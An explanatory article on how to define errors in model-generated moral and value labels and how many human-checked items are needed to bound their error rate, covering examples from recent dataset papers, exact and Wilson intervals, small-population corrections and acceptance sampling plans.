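# How many human checks are needed to bound the error rate of machine-made moral labels

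## What is a spot check of machine-made moral labels, and what counts as an error?

In a spot check of machine-made moral labels, people judge whether the labels on a sample of items from a dataset are right. A language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text) has given every item in the dataset a label such as "morally wrong" or "loyalty". Researchers use these datasets to test how AI systems handle moral questions, to find out which values the systems favour, and sometimes to train them. Paying people to label thousands of scenarios takes a lot of time and money, so a model often writes the scenarios, labels them, or does both, and people check only perhaps 50 to 200 items. The check produces a percentage, which readers tend to take as a grade for the whole dataset.

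How reliable the percentage is depends on the size of the sample and how the researchers drew it. But they first have to decide what counts as an error, which is harder than it sounds for moral labels. On one well-documented set of labels, the error rate goes from 5% to 39% depending on the definition used.

### How a dataset gets its percentage

Researchers start with a list of labels, such as ten values, or just "wrong" and "not wrong". A model then writes scenarios to fit each label, or reads existing texts and assigns a label to each. Some teams add a filter, such as discarding every item on which two models disagree. Human checkers then review a sample of what remains, and the researchers report the share of labels the checkers accepted.

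*Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) provides a clear example of a spot check. Ayad and Mitra wanted questions in which a user asks a chatbot who was wrong in a quarrel. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini write three questions for each combination of 23 types of dilemma and 10 relationships (partner, coworker and so on), 690 in all. The dilemma and relationship named in the prompt serve as labels for the finished question. Two people then judged whether each question in a random sample of 100 sounded human, fitted its dilemma and relationship, and stayed within low-stakes personal conflict. The paper reports that 85% "met all three criteria" and that the two people agreed 94% of the time. They therefore probably disagreed on some questions, and the 85% figure alone doesn't show whether those were counted as meeting the criteria.

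Other teams show the checkers the label and ask for a yes or no. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, did this with 200 random scenarios from a dataset of 4,652 entries about conflicting values. They report that "over 98.29%" of the labels were consistent with human judgment. No whole number of items out of 200 gives exactly 98.29%, so the figure may be the share of all the annotators' individual verdicts that agreed with the labels, rather than the share of items labeled correctly.

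An invented item shows what a checker faces:

> Ines turns down a better-paid job abroad so that she can go on looking after her father, as her mother once did for her own parents.
>
> Machine label: Benevolence

One checker agrees, because Ines acts for the welfare of someone close to her. Another notices the remark about her mother and picks Tradition. Neither has been careless, and it is not obvious whether this item should count as an error.

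Some vocabulary helps here. The *machine label* is the moral or value label that the model assigned. The *population* is the full set of released items, and the *sample* is the part of it that people check. The *reference judgment* is the human verdict against which a machine label counts as right or wrong. The *error rate* is the share of all items in the population whose machine label conflicts with the reference judgment. With $N$ items, machine labels $m_i$ and reference judgments $r_i$, that is

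$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[m_i \neq r_i],$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. The checkers supply $r_i$ for only $n$ of the items. If they find $x$ conflicts, $x/n$ is an estimate of $p$. For Ayad and Mitra, $N$ is 690, $n$ is 100 and $x$ is 15, if a question that misses any criterion counts as an error.

Agreement between checkers measures how consistently they judge, not how often the labels are wrong. Two checkers who rejected every label would agree perfectly. Papers sometimes report agreement where an error rate would go. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models write moral scenarios and reasoning about them, then asked judges with at least graduate-level education to rate the reasoning. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 for one task and 0.70 for the other, where 1 is perfect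 agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

### Conflict with whom?

The formula depends on how the team defines $r_i$. To choose a sample size, a team first needs to set an acceptable error rate, but "at most 5%" is meaningless until the team specifies what a label must conflict with to count as an error. That could be one checker's verdict, the majority verdict of several checkers, or the verdicts of all of them. It could also be an expert's verdict, though an expert is still a single checker with better credentials.

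The measured error rate can depend heavily on which annotator rejections count as errors. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) had a model write workplace scenarios, each meant to centre on one of 21 organisational values, and two annotators checked 20 of them. One annotator approved the assigned value in 17 cases and the other in 16. Both approved in 14 cases, so at least one approved in 17 + 16 − 14 = 19. The error rate in the sample is 5% if an error needs two rejections, 15% or 20% if a single annotator decides, and 30% if one rejection is enough.

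Twenty items are too few to conclude much about anything else. The same spread appears in a much larger study, which involved no sampling because people checked every item.

### One thousand Russian texts

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise the value that a short text expresses. The labels are the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges them in a circle so that neighbours express compatible motives. For example, Benevolence (the welfare of people close to us) is next to Universalism (the welfare of everyone and of nature). The test set has 1,000 Russian texts, 100 for each value. Two models, ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini, had independently given each text the same label.

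Twelve annotators then labeled the set, two per text, using a guide with definitions and examples. Each screen showed one text and the ten values, and the annotator had to pick exactly one value. At least one of the two annotators picked the machine label for 950 texts, and both did for 611. Of the 2,000 individual judgments, 78.1% matched the machine label. The two annotators agreed with each other on 624 texts (62.4%).

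The remaining counts follow by subtraction. On 339 texts exactly one person supported the machine label, and on 50 nobody did. The two people agreed on 624 texts but jointly backed the machine label on only 611, so on 13 texts they agreed on some other value. That gives several error rates for one set of labels:

| What counts as an error | Count | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both people agree on a different value (only texts on which they agree) | 13 of 624 texts | 2.1% |
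| Neither person picks the machine label | 50 of 1,000 texts | 5.0% |
| A single person's pick differs from the machine label | 439 of 2,000 judgments | 22.0% |
| At least one person picks a different value | 389 of 1,000 texts | 38.9% |

Chetvergov and colleagues give the 95.0% first, with a Wilson interval of 93.5% to 96.2%. A Wilson interval is an approximate confidence interval for a proportion that works well near 0% and 100%. If the population is the 1,000 released texts, people checked all of them, so 95.0% is a count and needs no interval. The interval makes sense for an imagined larger supply of texts selected by the same procedure. It doesn't explain the gap between 5% and 39%, which comes entirely from the definition of an error and would stay the same with a million texts.

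The error count also depends on the number of checkers. If a third person had labelled every text, the number of texts that every checker rejects could not have risen, and the number that at least one checker rejects could not have fallen. Each added annotator therefore makes "supported by at least one annotator" an easier test to pass, so the phrase means different things in papers with different numbers of annotators.

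Some of the 22% would also have occurred with any set of labels, because when two people pick different values for a text, its label must conflict with at least one of them. The two annotators differed on 376 texts, so even the best possible labels would have conflicted with 376 of the 2,000 judgments, or 18.8%. The actual labels conflicted with 439, about three percentage points more. Most of the apparent error is therefore disagreement between the annotators.

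All of this concerns texts that the researchers had picked for clarity. ValueLlama first labelled 70,649 candidate texts. GPT-4.1-mini then relabelled 43,165 of them, with the option of answering "none", and the two models agreed on 14,516, about a third of those it relabelled. For each value, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring agreed texts, with at most 60 from any one source. The selection was much stricter for some values than for others because Security had 4,136 agreed texts to choose from and Benevolence had 425.

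The human check therefore provides almost no information about the error rate in the rest of the pool. When two models label the same text differently, at most one of them can match a single reference judgment. In the published counts, the models differed on 28,649 of the 43,165 texts, so the average of their two error rates across all 43,165 must be at least 33%. Anyone who assumed a 5% error rate for either model on new texts would be relying on a figure from texts selected because the models agreed. Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement filter "emphasizes clear examples" and that natural ambiguity may differ. Even on these clear examples, two people using the same guide picked different values more than a third of the time.

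### Items without an agreed answer

Machine labels conflict with human ratings more often when the human checkers disagree with each other. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model rate 229 short descriptions of acts on a five-step scale from extreme wrong (−2) to extreme virtue (+2). Returning a lost wallet with the cash inside, for instance, is a +1. Three annotators who did not see the model's ratings then rated the same acts. The model's label matched the median human rating on 207 acts, an error rate of 9.6%. On the 191 acts where all three annotators gave the same rating, it matched on 187, an error rate of 2.1%. The other 18 of the 22 mismatches were on the 38 acts where the annotators disagreed. What counts as an error also depends on how far a label may be from the median. If labels one step away are accepted as correct, only one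 error remains among the 229.

People disagree more about dilemmas than about plain acts. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 items from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral conflicts. Any two of them agreed on the right decision only about 65% to 69% of the time, even though they were shown the consequences of each action. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a decision benefits the person in the story, so they could evidently follow the stories and use the form, and carelessness is unlikely to explain their split over what is right. By the same arithmetic as before, any set of labels for those decisions would conflict with a single checker roughly one time in six.

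Some researchers remove items on which annotators disagree. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses ambiguous scenarios from an earlier collection, MoralChoice, but leaves out those on which annotators did not agree about whether an action breaks a moral rule. This makes the error rate on the remaining scenarios easier to interpret, but the population no longer includes the hard cases.

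Language researchers have long faced the problem of telling whether a disagreement between annotators reflects a mistake or two defensible readings. *VariErr NLI* (2024) is an attempt to separate the two in a task with no moral content, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their choices, and two months later they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it now rejected it. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, analysed the same data under two definitions of error. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items when an error meant a label that conflicted with the consensus, but about a third lower when it meant a label that its own annotator later rejected. Part of the ninefold difference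 probably comes from how ambiguity was measured, since the researchers derived that measure from the annotations themselves. Even so, annotators tended to stand by their own labels on the items where they disagreed most with one another.

### A majority, or the spread of answers

Two views of the reference judgment follow from this. The practical view is that a majority is good enough as long as nobody mistakes it for the moral truth. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They collected three human judgments on each of 500 moral questions and used the majority "as a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". They excluded items without a usable majority from the calculation, and they warn that a majority can obscure a minority's reasons.

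The opposing view is that a contested item has no single right label, and that researchers should compare a model's answers with the whole spread of human answers. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how researchers collect labels, argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives by treating disagreement as noise. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues found that about 17% of human answers went against the majority across 14 choices between two patients who both needed a kidney. A model that always gave the majority answer would score no errors against a majority reference, despite never giving the minority answer.

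Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built a test on this principle. They gathered 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, with 51,776 human judgments, and asked models about each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. They then took the difference between the share of human answers and the share of model answers that called the behaviour acceptable. If 55% of people find an act acceptable and a model says "acceptable" every time, the model agrees with the majority but is still off by 0.45 on this measure. The difference was small where people agreed and grew as they disagreed more.

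The objection seems right about what a majority label means, but applying it to a spot check would require more judgments per item than spot checks collect. Russo and colleagues had an average of 32 judgments per dilemma, whereas a typical check has two or three. With three yes-or-no verdicts, the share of yes verdicts can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Most of the datasets at issue also have one label per item, which their users treat as right or wrong. For these datasets, the number of conflicts is the natural measure, provided that authors say what the labels conflict with and separately report how many items the checkers disagreed on.

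From here on, an error is a conflict between the machine label and a stated reference judgment. To define that judgment, a team must decide in advance who judges, how many people judge each item, how their verdicts are combined, how close a label must be to the result, and what happens to items without a verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gives a rule that is about as precise as it needs to be. At least two thirds of the annotators must choose the intended answer and the intended kind of standard (moral or not, for example), the median moral rating must fall in a set range, and fewer than half may flag the item as unclear. A strict subset keeps only items on which the annotators were unanimous on both choices. With three annotators, two thirds means two, the same as a simple majority, but with five it rounds up to four, one more than a majority.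 The reference judgment can still be wrong, since checkers make mistakes, but the error rate is now a definite number that a sample can estimate. For the Russian texts, it is 5.0% if both annotators must reject a label for it to count as an error, and 38.9% if one rejection is enough.

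## What error rates can 50, 100 or 200 checked items rule out?

Suppose a team has defined what counts as an error, checks 100 items drawn at random from its dataset, and finds no wrong labels. The rest of the dataset may well contain some. If 1% of the labels are wrong, about 37% of random samples of 100 items will contain no errors. If 10% are wrong, fewer than one sample in 30,000 will contain none. A sample without errors is therefore strong evidence against a high error rate but not against a low one, and how low a rate it can rule out depends on how many items the team checked.

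Few teams calculate what error rate their sample can rule out. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often choose the number of items to check ad hoc, and that the few papers it found with an error rate gave it as a single number with no interval. The calculation behind the figures below assumes that the team drew the items at random and independently, and that the checkers never misapply the reference judgment. Real checks often don't meet these assumptions, and they usually leave more uncertainty than the figures suggest.

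### When the checkers find no errors

Let $p$ be the error rate in a large dataset. One randomly drawn item has a right label with probability $1-p$, so $n$ items all have right labels with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean sample becomes. By convention, a clean sample rules out every error rate that would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives solves

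$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This upper bound is 5.8% for 50 clean items, 3.0% for 100 and 1.5% for 200. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2023), a quality-control standard for factories and laboratories, gives the same formula and values. In a dataset of 10,000 items, the bound is about 580 wrong labels after 50 clean items and about 150 after 200.

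The bound is a worst case, not an estimate of the error rate. The chance of finding no errors in 50 checked items is 50% if the true error rate is 1.4%, and 5% if it is 5.8%. Both rates are compatible with a sample that has no errors, but the lower rate makes that result ten times as likely.

The bound can be estimated without a calculator. Taking logarithms of the equation gives $n\ln(1-p_U) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$, and for small rates $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits it to the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. For smaller samples the rule gives too high a bound. For 10 items with no errors, it gives 30%, while the formula gives 25.9%.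 For 50 items, the rule gives 6.0% and the formula gives 5.8%.

Planning a check means running the formula backwards. To rule out an error rate of $p$ or more with a clean sample, a team needs at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ items:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Halving the error rate you want to rule out roughly doubles the number of checks needed. Finding no errors in 50 items is not quite enough to support the claim that at least 95% of the labels are right, and finding none in 200 is not enough to support a claim of at least 99%.

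The formula can also give the confidence level when the sample size and target error rate are fixed. If 100 checked items contain no errors, we can be 99.4% confident that the error rate is below 5%, 87% confident that it is below 2%, and only 63% confident that it is below 1%.

### When they find some

Most checks turn up a few errors. The same reasoning then needs the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of errors in $n$ independent draws. Clopper and Pearson worked out the resulting interval in 1934, and statisticians usually call it the exact interval because it uses the binomial distribution itself, with no approximation. Write $b(k,p)$ for the binomial probability of exactly $k$ errors when the true rate is $p$:

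$$b(k,p) = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}\,(1-p)^{n-k}\,p^k.$$

If the checkers find $x$ errors, the interval's lower limit $p_L$ and upper limit $p_U$ solve

$$b(x,p_L)+\dots+b(n,p_L) = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad b(0,p_U)+\dots+b(x,p_U) = \frac{\alpha}{2},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The left-hand sum is the chance of finding $x$ errors or more, and the right-hand sum is the chance of finding $x$ or fewer.

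If checkers find 5 errors in a sample of 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The interval excludes higher rates because, even at 11.3%, a sample would contain 5 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time. It excludes rates below 1.6% because 5 or more errors would be just as rare at that rate.

A team that only wants to claim that the error rate is at most some value can drop the lower limit and use the whole 5% for the upper one. It then solves the right-hand equation with $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha/2$, which gives the clean-sample formula when $x = 0$. The table gives this one-sided upper bound first and the two-sided interval in brackets.

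| Errors found | 50 items | 100 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% (0–7.1%) | 3.0% (0–3.6%) | 1.5% (0–1.8%) |
| 1 | 9.1% (0.05–10.6%) | 4.7% (0.03–5.4%) | 2.3% (0.01–2.8%) |
| 2 | 12.1% (0.5–13.7%) | 6.2% (0.2–7.0%) | 3.1% (0.1–3.6%) |
| 5 | 19.9% (3.3–21.8%) | 10.2% (1.6–11.3%) | 5.2% (0.8–5.7%) |
| 10 | 31.6% (10.0–33.7%) | 16.4% (4.9–17.6%) | 8.3% (2.4–9.0%) |

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) explains that the exact confidence limits are percentiles of a beta distribution, which any spreadsheet can compute. For $x$ errors in $n$ checked items, the one-sided upper bound is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$. The rule of three also extends to samples with errors. The approximate bound is 3.0, 4.7, 6.3, 10.5 or 17.0 divided by $n$ for 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 errors, respectively. These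 multipliers are slightly too high because they come from the Poisson distribution, which is close to the binomial when errors are rare.

In a sample of 100, finding one error instead of none raises the observed rate by one point but the upper bound by 1.7 points. This matters for moral labels because checkers often have to decide whether a label such as "Benevolence" is wrong or merely debatable. One such decision can determine whether the team can claim an error rate of at most 3.0% or at most 4.7%.

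The table also shows that doubling the sample lowers the upper bound less when the sample contains errors. Five errors in 100 items and ten in 200 both give an observed rate of 5%, but the upper bound falls only from 10.2% to 8.3%. With no errors in either sample, doubling the size halves the bound. By Thulin's calculation, a team that expects a true error rate of 5% needs 329 items for a two-sided interval five percentage points wide.

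### One limit or two

Both numbers in each cell of the table are labeled "95%", and papers don't always make clear which convention they follow. The one-sided bound has a 5% chance of falling below the true error rate. The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper limit is higher and is the same as a one-sided 97.5% bound.

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided limit changes the sample size. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Sampling Plans*, tables for its inspectors of medical-device makers, require 35 clean records to set a 95% limit at 10%, and 72 to set it at 5%. These numbers fit the two-sided convention, while the one-sided convention needs only 29 and 59. Eypasch and colleagues describe $3/n$ as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, but the two-sided limit for a clean sample is closer to $3.7/n$.

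A one-sided bound usually suits a spot check better, because the concern is how high the error rate could be. A two-sided interval is more useful when a team wants to compare two datasets or show that a label set is clearly bad. For example, ten errors in 50 items give an interval of 10.0% to 33.7%, and the lower limit may be the more important finding. The team should choose between the two methods before it sees the result, so that it can't pick the one that gives the more flattering number.

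### What the 95% refers to

A 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound. Levine (2015) explains this in *Statistical Sampling Applied to Electronic Discovery*, a guide for lawyers who search large document collections, by considering all the samples that someone could have drawn. If the team drew every possible sample of 100 items from a dataset and calculated an upper bound from each, at least 95% of those bounds would be at or above the true error rate. The team has only one sample and can't tell whether its bound is among that 95%.

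The 95% confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound in the long run, not the probability that the error rate is below 5.8% after one clean sample of 50. ASTM's definitions also say that confidence applies to the long run and not to any particular interval, but a later passage wrongly describes it as the probability that the unknown value is no higher than the bound.

An invented example shows how much the two readings can differ. Suppose 100 teams each check 50 items, and 80 of their datasets have an error rate of 6% while the other 20 have a rate of 1%. About 3.6 of the 6% datasets and 12.1 of the 1% datasets will produce a sample with no errors, and each of those teams will report an upper bound of 5.8%. Of these roughly 16 reports, 23% are wrong because the true rate is 6%. The method still meets its 95% guarantee, because only about 3.6 of all 100 teams report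 a bound that is too low. A team that finds even one error reports a bound of 9.1% or more, which is above both true rates.

A team can't calculate the probability that a particular dataset's error rate is below 5.8% from a spot check alone. It would also need to know how common datasets with low and high error rates are.

### Why the textbook interval fails for low error rates

Many papers print a different interval, the one in nearly every introductory statistics course. Its name is the Wald interval. It takes the observed rate $\hat p = x/n$ and adds and subtracts a margin:

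$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

The square root estimates how much the observed rate varies from sample to sample, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. But the estimate of the variation comes from the same sample as the observed rate. If the checkers find no errors, $\hat p$ and the margin are both zero, and the formula gives an error rate of exactly 0%.

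If the true error rate is 2%, a check of 50 items finds no errors 36% of the time ($0.98^{50} = 0.364$), and the interval then misses the true rate. Nearly all other samples give an interval that contains 2%, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate about 64% of the time.

Statisticians call this share the coverage of an interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed the Wald interval's coverage for many sample sizes and true rates, and found that it changes erratically even when the sample is large. With 100 items, coverage is 95.2% if the true rate is 10.6% and 91.1% if it is 10.7%. With a true rate of 0.5%, coverage climbs steadily as the sample grows, reaches 94.5% at 591 items, and falls to 79.2% at 592.

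The last jump comes from samples with exactly one error, which make up about 15% of all samples at these sizes. With 591 items, such a sample gives an interval whose upper end is 0.5006%, just high enough to include the true rate of 0.5%. With 592 items, the upper end falls to 0.4997%, so the interval no longer includes the true rate.

Textbooks warn against using the interval when the error rate is near 0% or 100%, and typically require at least 5 or 10 expected errors. Brown and colleagues collected such rules from 11 popular texts and found them unreliable. Even when at least five errors are expected, the interval's worst coverage approaches about 87% as samples grow. A good label set would rarely meet these rules anyway, because a sample of 100 items has at least five expected errors only if the true error rate is at least 5%.

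Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, simulated an auditor checking random facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short factual statements. The auditor checks at least 30 facts and stops once the confidence interval extends no more than five percentage points either side of the estimate. On a database in which 99% of the facts are right, the Wald interval contained the true figure in only 20% of the 1,000 runs. This is mainly because about 74% of samples of 30 facts from such a database contain no error, which gives the interval zero width, so the auditor stops at once. With the Wilson interval, the auditor checked 40 facts on average instead of 33, and the interval contained the true figure 99% of the time.

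The Wald formula also gives the popular sample size of 385 items, which Levine tabulates for a margin of five points at 95% confidence. This figure assumes a true rate of 50%, a sensible worst case for an opinion poll. It is unsuitable for labels that are mostly right, where the aim is to rule out a given error rate. Finding no errors in 59 checked items is enough to rule out a rate of 5%.

### Wilson, Jeffreys and the dispute over exact intervals

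The Wilson interval repairs the Wald formula with one change. It goes through the candidate error rates one at a time and asks whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the candidate, using the standard deviation that the candidate itself implies. Solving for the candidates that pass gives, with $z = 1.96$,

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4}}.$$

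The centre of the Wilson interval is a little closer to 50% than the observed rate, and its width is never zero. When the sample contains no errors, the interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or about $3.84/(n+3.84)$. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (2021) notes that this upper limit resembles the rule of three, $3/n$, but still works for fewer than three items, where $3/n$ exceeds 100%.

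The Jeffreys interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts with a distribution of plausible error rates (the prior) and updates it with the data. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for someone who claims no advance knowledge. With $x$ errors in $n$ checked items, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $x + \tfrac12$ and $n - x + \tfrac12$, except that the lower limit is set to zero when the sample has no errors.

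| Two-sided 95% interval | 0 errors in 50 | 5 errors in 100 | Coverage for 50 items and a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0–0% | 0.7–9.3% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0–7.1% | 2.2–11.2% | 92% |
| Jeffreys | 0–4.9% | 1.9–10.6% | 98% |
| Exact | 0–7.1% | 1.6–11.3% | 98% |

With five errors in 100, the last three methods hardly differ. The choice matters most when the checkers find few errors or none.

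Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40, and Agresti and Coull's simplified version of Wilson's interval for larger ones. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative". Because the number of errors is a whole number, no fixed rule can cover the true rate exactly 95% of the time. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95% and is often well above it, while Wilson's moves up and down around 95%. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) similarly calls the standard Wilson interval a good choice.

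Several statisticians disagreed in comments published with the 2001 paper. George Casella objected that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta rejected the premise that covering too often is as bad as covering too rarely. Brown and colleagues replied that most statistical models are approximations, so a 95% interval should be right about 95% of the time but need not guarantee it. They conceded that the binomial model is sometimes very nearly true.

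The guarantee makes the exact interval longer. According to Thulin, it is on average longer than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval by about $1/n$, which is two percentage points for 50 items, one for 100 and half a point for 200. Some exact methods produce shorter intervals, but they have odd properties. With one of them, a 90% interval can extend beyond the 95% interval for the same data.

For spot checks the exact interval seems the better choice, mainly because the question is one-sided. Much of the praise for Wilson's method concerns two-sided coverage, where caution on one side can make up for misses on the other. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the method looks better in two-tailed plots than in one-tailed ones. For a sample of 50 with no errors, the one-sided Wilson bound (with $z = 1.645$) is 5.1%, below the exact bound of 5.8%. But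 a dataset with a true error rate of 5.2% yields such a sample about 7% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows, so the Wilson bound should not exclude that rate.

Average coverage is also a weak guide to how intervals perform at low error rates. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that, for samples of 20, mean coverage is 85.1% for Wald intervals and 95.3% for Wilson intervals. These means are taken across the full range of true rates, including 50%, but a team that checks machine labels is nearly always dealing with rates at the low end.

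The fact that models are only approximate is also a poor reason to choose the less cautious formula here. When a spot check doesn't fit the binomial model, because the items resemble each other or the checkers accept wrong labels, the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formula gives.

### Using what the team already knows

A Bayesian would say that all this caution throws information away. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes that case for samples with no errors. It argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" by stating what you believed beforehand, updating it, and reporting the whole resulting distribution. It also warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can conflict, as they do for 50 items with no errors. The Jeffreys prior puts 95% of the probability below an error rate of 3.8%, while a prior that treats all rates from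 0% to 100% as equally likely puts it below 5.7%. The second figure nearly matches the exact bound, and the first is a third lower solely because of the choice of prior.

A prior based on real information is easier to defend. Suppose a team has already checked 50 items from a very similar batch by the same model and found two errors. If it gives those results full weight by using a beta prior with parameters 2 and 48, then 50 clean items from the new batch bring its best estimate of the error rate to 2% and its 95% bound to 4.7%. However, readers must accept that the batches are alike. A paper can report such a result, but it should also give the exact bound, which depends only on the new sample.

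The Bayesian critics are clearly right that combining worst-case bounds gives misleading results in practice. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds when people combine bounds from the rule of three. Suppose a team checks 100 items from each half of a dataset and finds no errors. Each half has a bound of 3.0%, and so does their average, but the 200 clean items together bound the overall rate at 1.5%. A figure for the whole dataset should therefore be calculated from the combined sample.

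### When the dataset is small

The binomial formulas treat the dataset as endless. In a small one, every checked item noticeably reduces the number of places where an error could hide. If a dataset has $N$ items, of which $D$ have wrong labels, the chance that a sample of $n$ different items contains none of them is

$$\frac{\binom{N-D}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}},$$

the number of samples that avoid every wrong label, divided by the number of all possible samples. This is the zero-error case of the hypergeometric distribution.

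Zhang and colleagues had a model rate 229 short act descriptions, and their annotators rated all of them too. Suppose that a team with a dataset of that size checks only 100 items and finds no errors. If five of the 229 labels were wrong, the sample would miss all five 5.5% of the time. If six were wrong, it would miss them all 3.0% of the time. Five is therefore the largest number of errors that the sample can't rule out at 95% confidence, which gives a bound of 5/229, or 2.2%, instead of the binomial 3.0%. ASTM's convention is to report the smallest number that is ruled out, so its bound would be six items, or 2.6%.

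The correction fades quickly as the dataset grows:

| Items in the dataset | 50 clean | 100 clean | 200 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 | 4.8% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 5.8% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| No limit | 5.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the binomial is accurate enough when the sample is less than a tenth of the dataset. They recommend the hypergeometric version of the exact interval for annotation projects, which often work in small batches and check a large part of each. For a sample of 100 from a dataset of several thousand items, the two versions differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

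The chance that a random draw hits a wrong label depends on the share of wrong labels, whatever the total, so checking 100 items out of 100,000 bounds the error rate almost as tightly as checking 100 out of 1,000. Marchesin and Silvello tested this by simulating audits of an artificial database of more than 100 million facts, 90% of them correct. With the Wilson interval, an audit needed 131 facts on average to estimate accuracy to within five percentage points. For a real database of 1,860 facts, 91% of them correct, it needed 116, and most of that small gap probably comes from the difference in accuracy.

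The correction applies only to the items in the dataset. As with the Russian texts, checking every item leaves nothing to estimate about those items, but they are only a sample of what the same procedure would produce. For new items, 229 correct labels out of 229 still give an upper bound of 1.3% on the error rate.

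## How does acceptance sampling decide whether a set of labels passes?

In acceptance sampling, a team decides before checking any labels how many it will check and how many errors it will tolerate. If the sample contains more errors than that, the whole set fails. Without a preset limit, a team that finds two errors in 100 checked labels can rule out error rates above 6.2%, but it still has to decide whether to release the labels, repair them or start again.

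Acceptance sampling began in manufacturing. Dodge and Romig described it in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929) as a way to keep bad batches of equipment out of the Bell telephone system without paying inspectors to examine every piece. The US military later used it on bullets, because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* in the handbook from NIST, the US standards agency.

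### Two error rates and two risks

A plan consists of a sample size $n$ and an acceptance number $c$, the largest number of errors at which the set still passes. To choose them, the team names a good error rate $p_1$, which it would be happy to release, and a bad rate $p_2$, which it wants to stop. It also sets two risks. The producer's risk $\alpha$ is the chance that a set with the good rate fails, and the consumer's risk $\beta$ is the chance that a set with the bad rate passes. If $X$ is the number of errors in the sample, the plan has to satisfy

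$$\Pr(X \le c \mid p_1) \ge 1-\alpha, \qquad \Pr(X \le c \mid p_2) \le \beta.$$

Sets with error rates between $p_1$ and $p_2$ may pass or fail. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the standard producer's risk as 5% and the standard consumer's risk as 10%.

Klie and colleagues, who brought acceptance sampling to data annotation, describe how to find the smallest plan. For a good rate of 2% and a bad rate of 10%, with the standard risks, the search starts with no errors allowed and finds two sample sizes. The first is the largest at which a set with 2% errors still passes at least 95% of the time. The second is the smallest at which a set with 10% errors passes at most 10% of the time. If the second is no larger than the first, the plan uses the second. Otherwise, the search allows one more error and repeats.

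| Errors allowed | Largest sample that is fair to a 2% set | Smallest sample that stops a 10% set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 18 | 38 |
| 2 | 41 | 52 |
| 3 | 69 | 65 |

The rule must allow at least three errors to meet all the conditions, so the plan is to check 65 items and pass the set if at most three labels are wrong.

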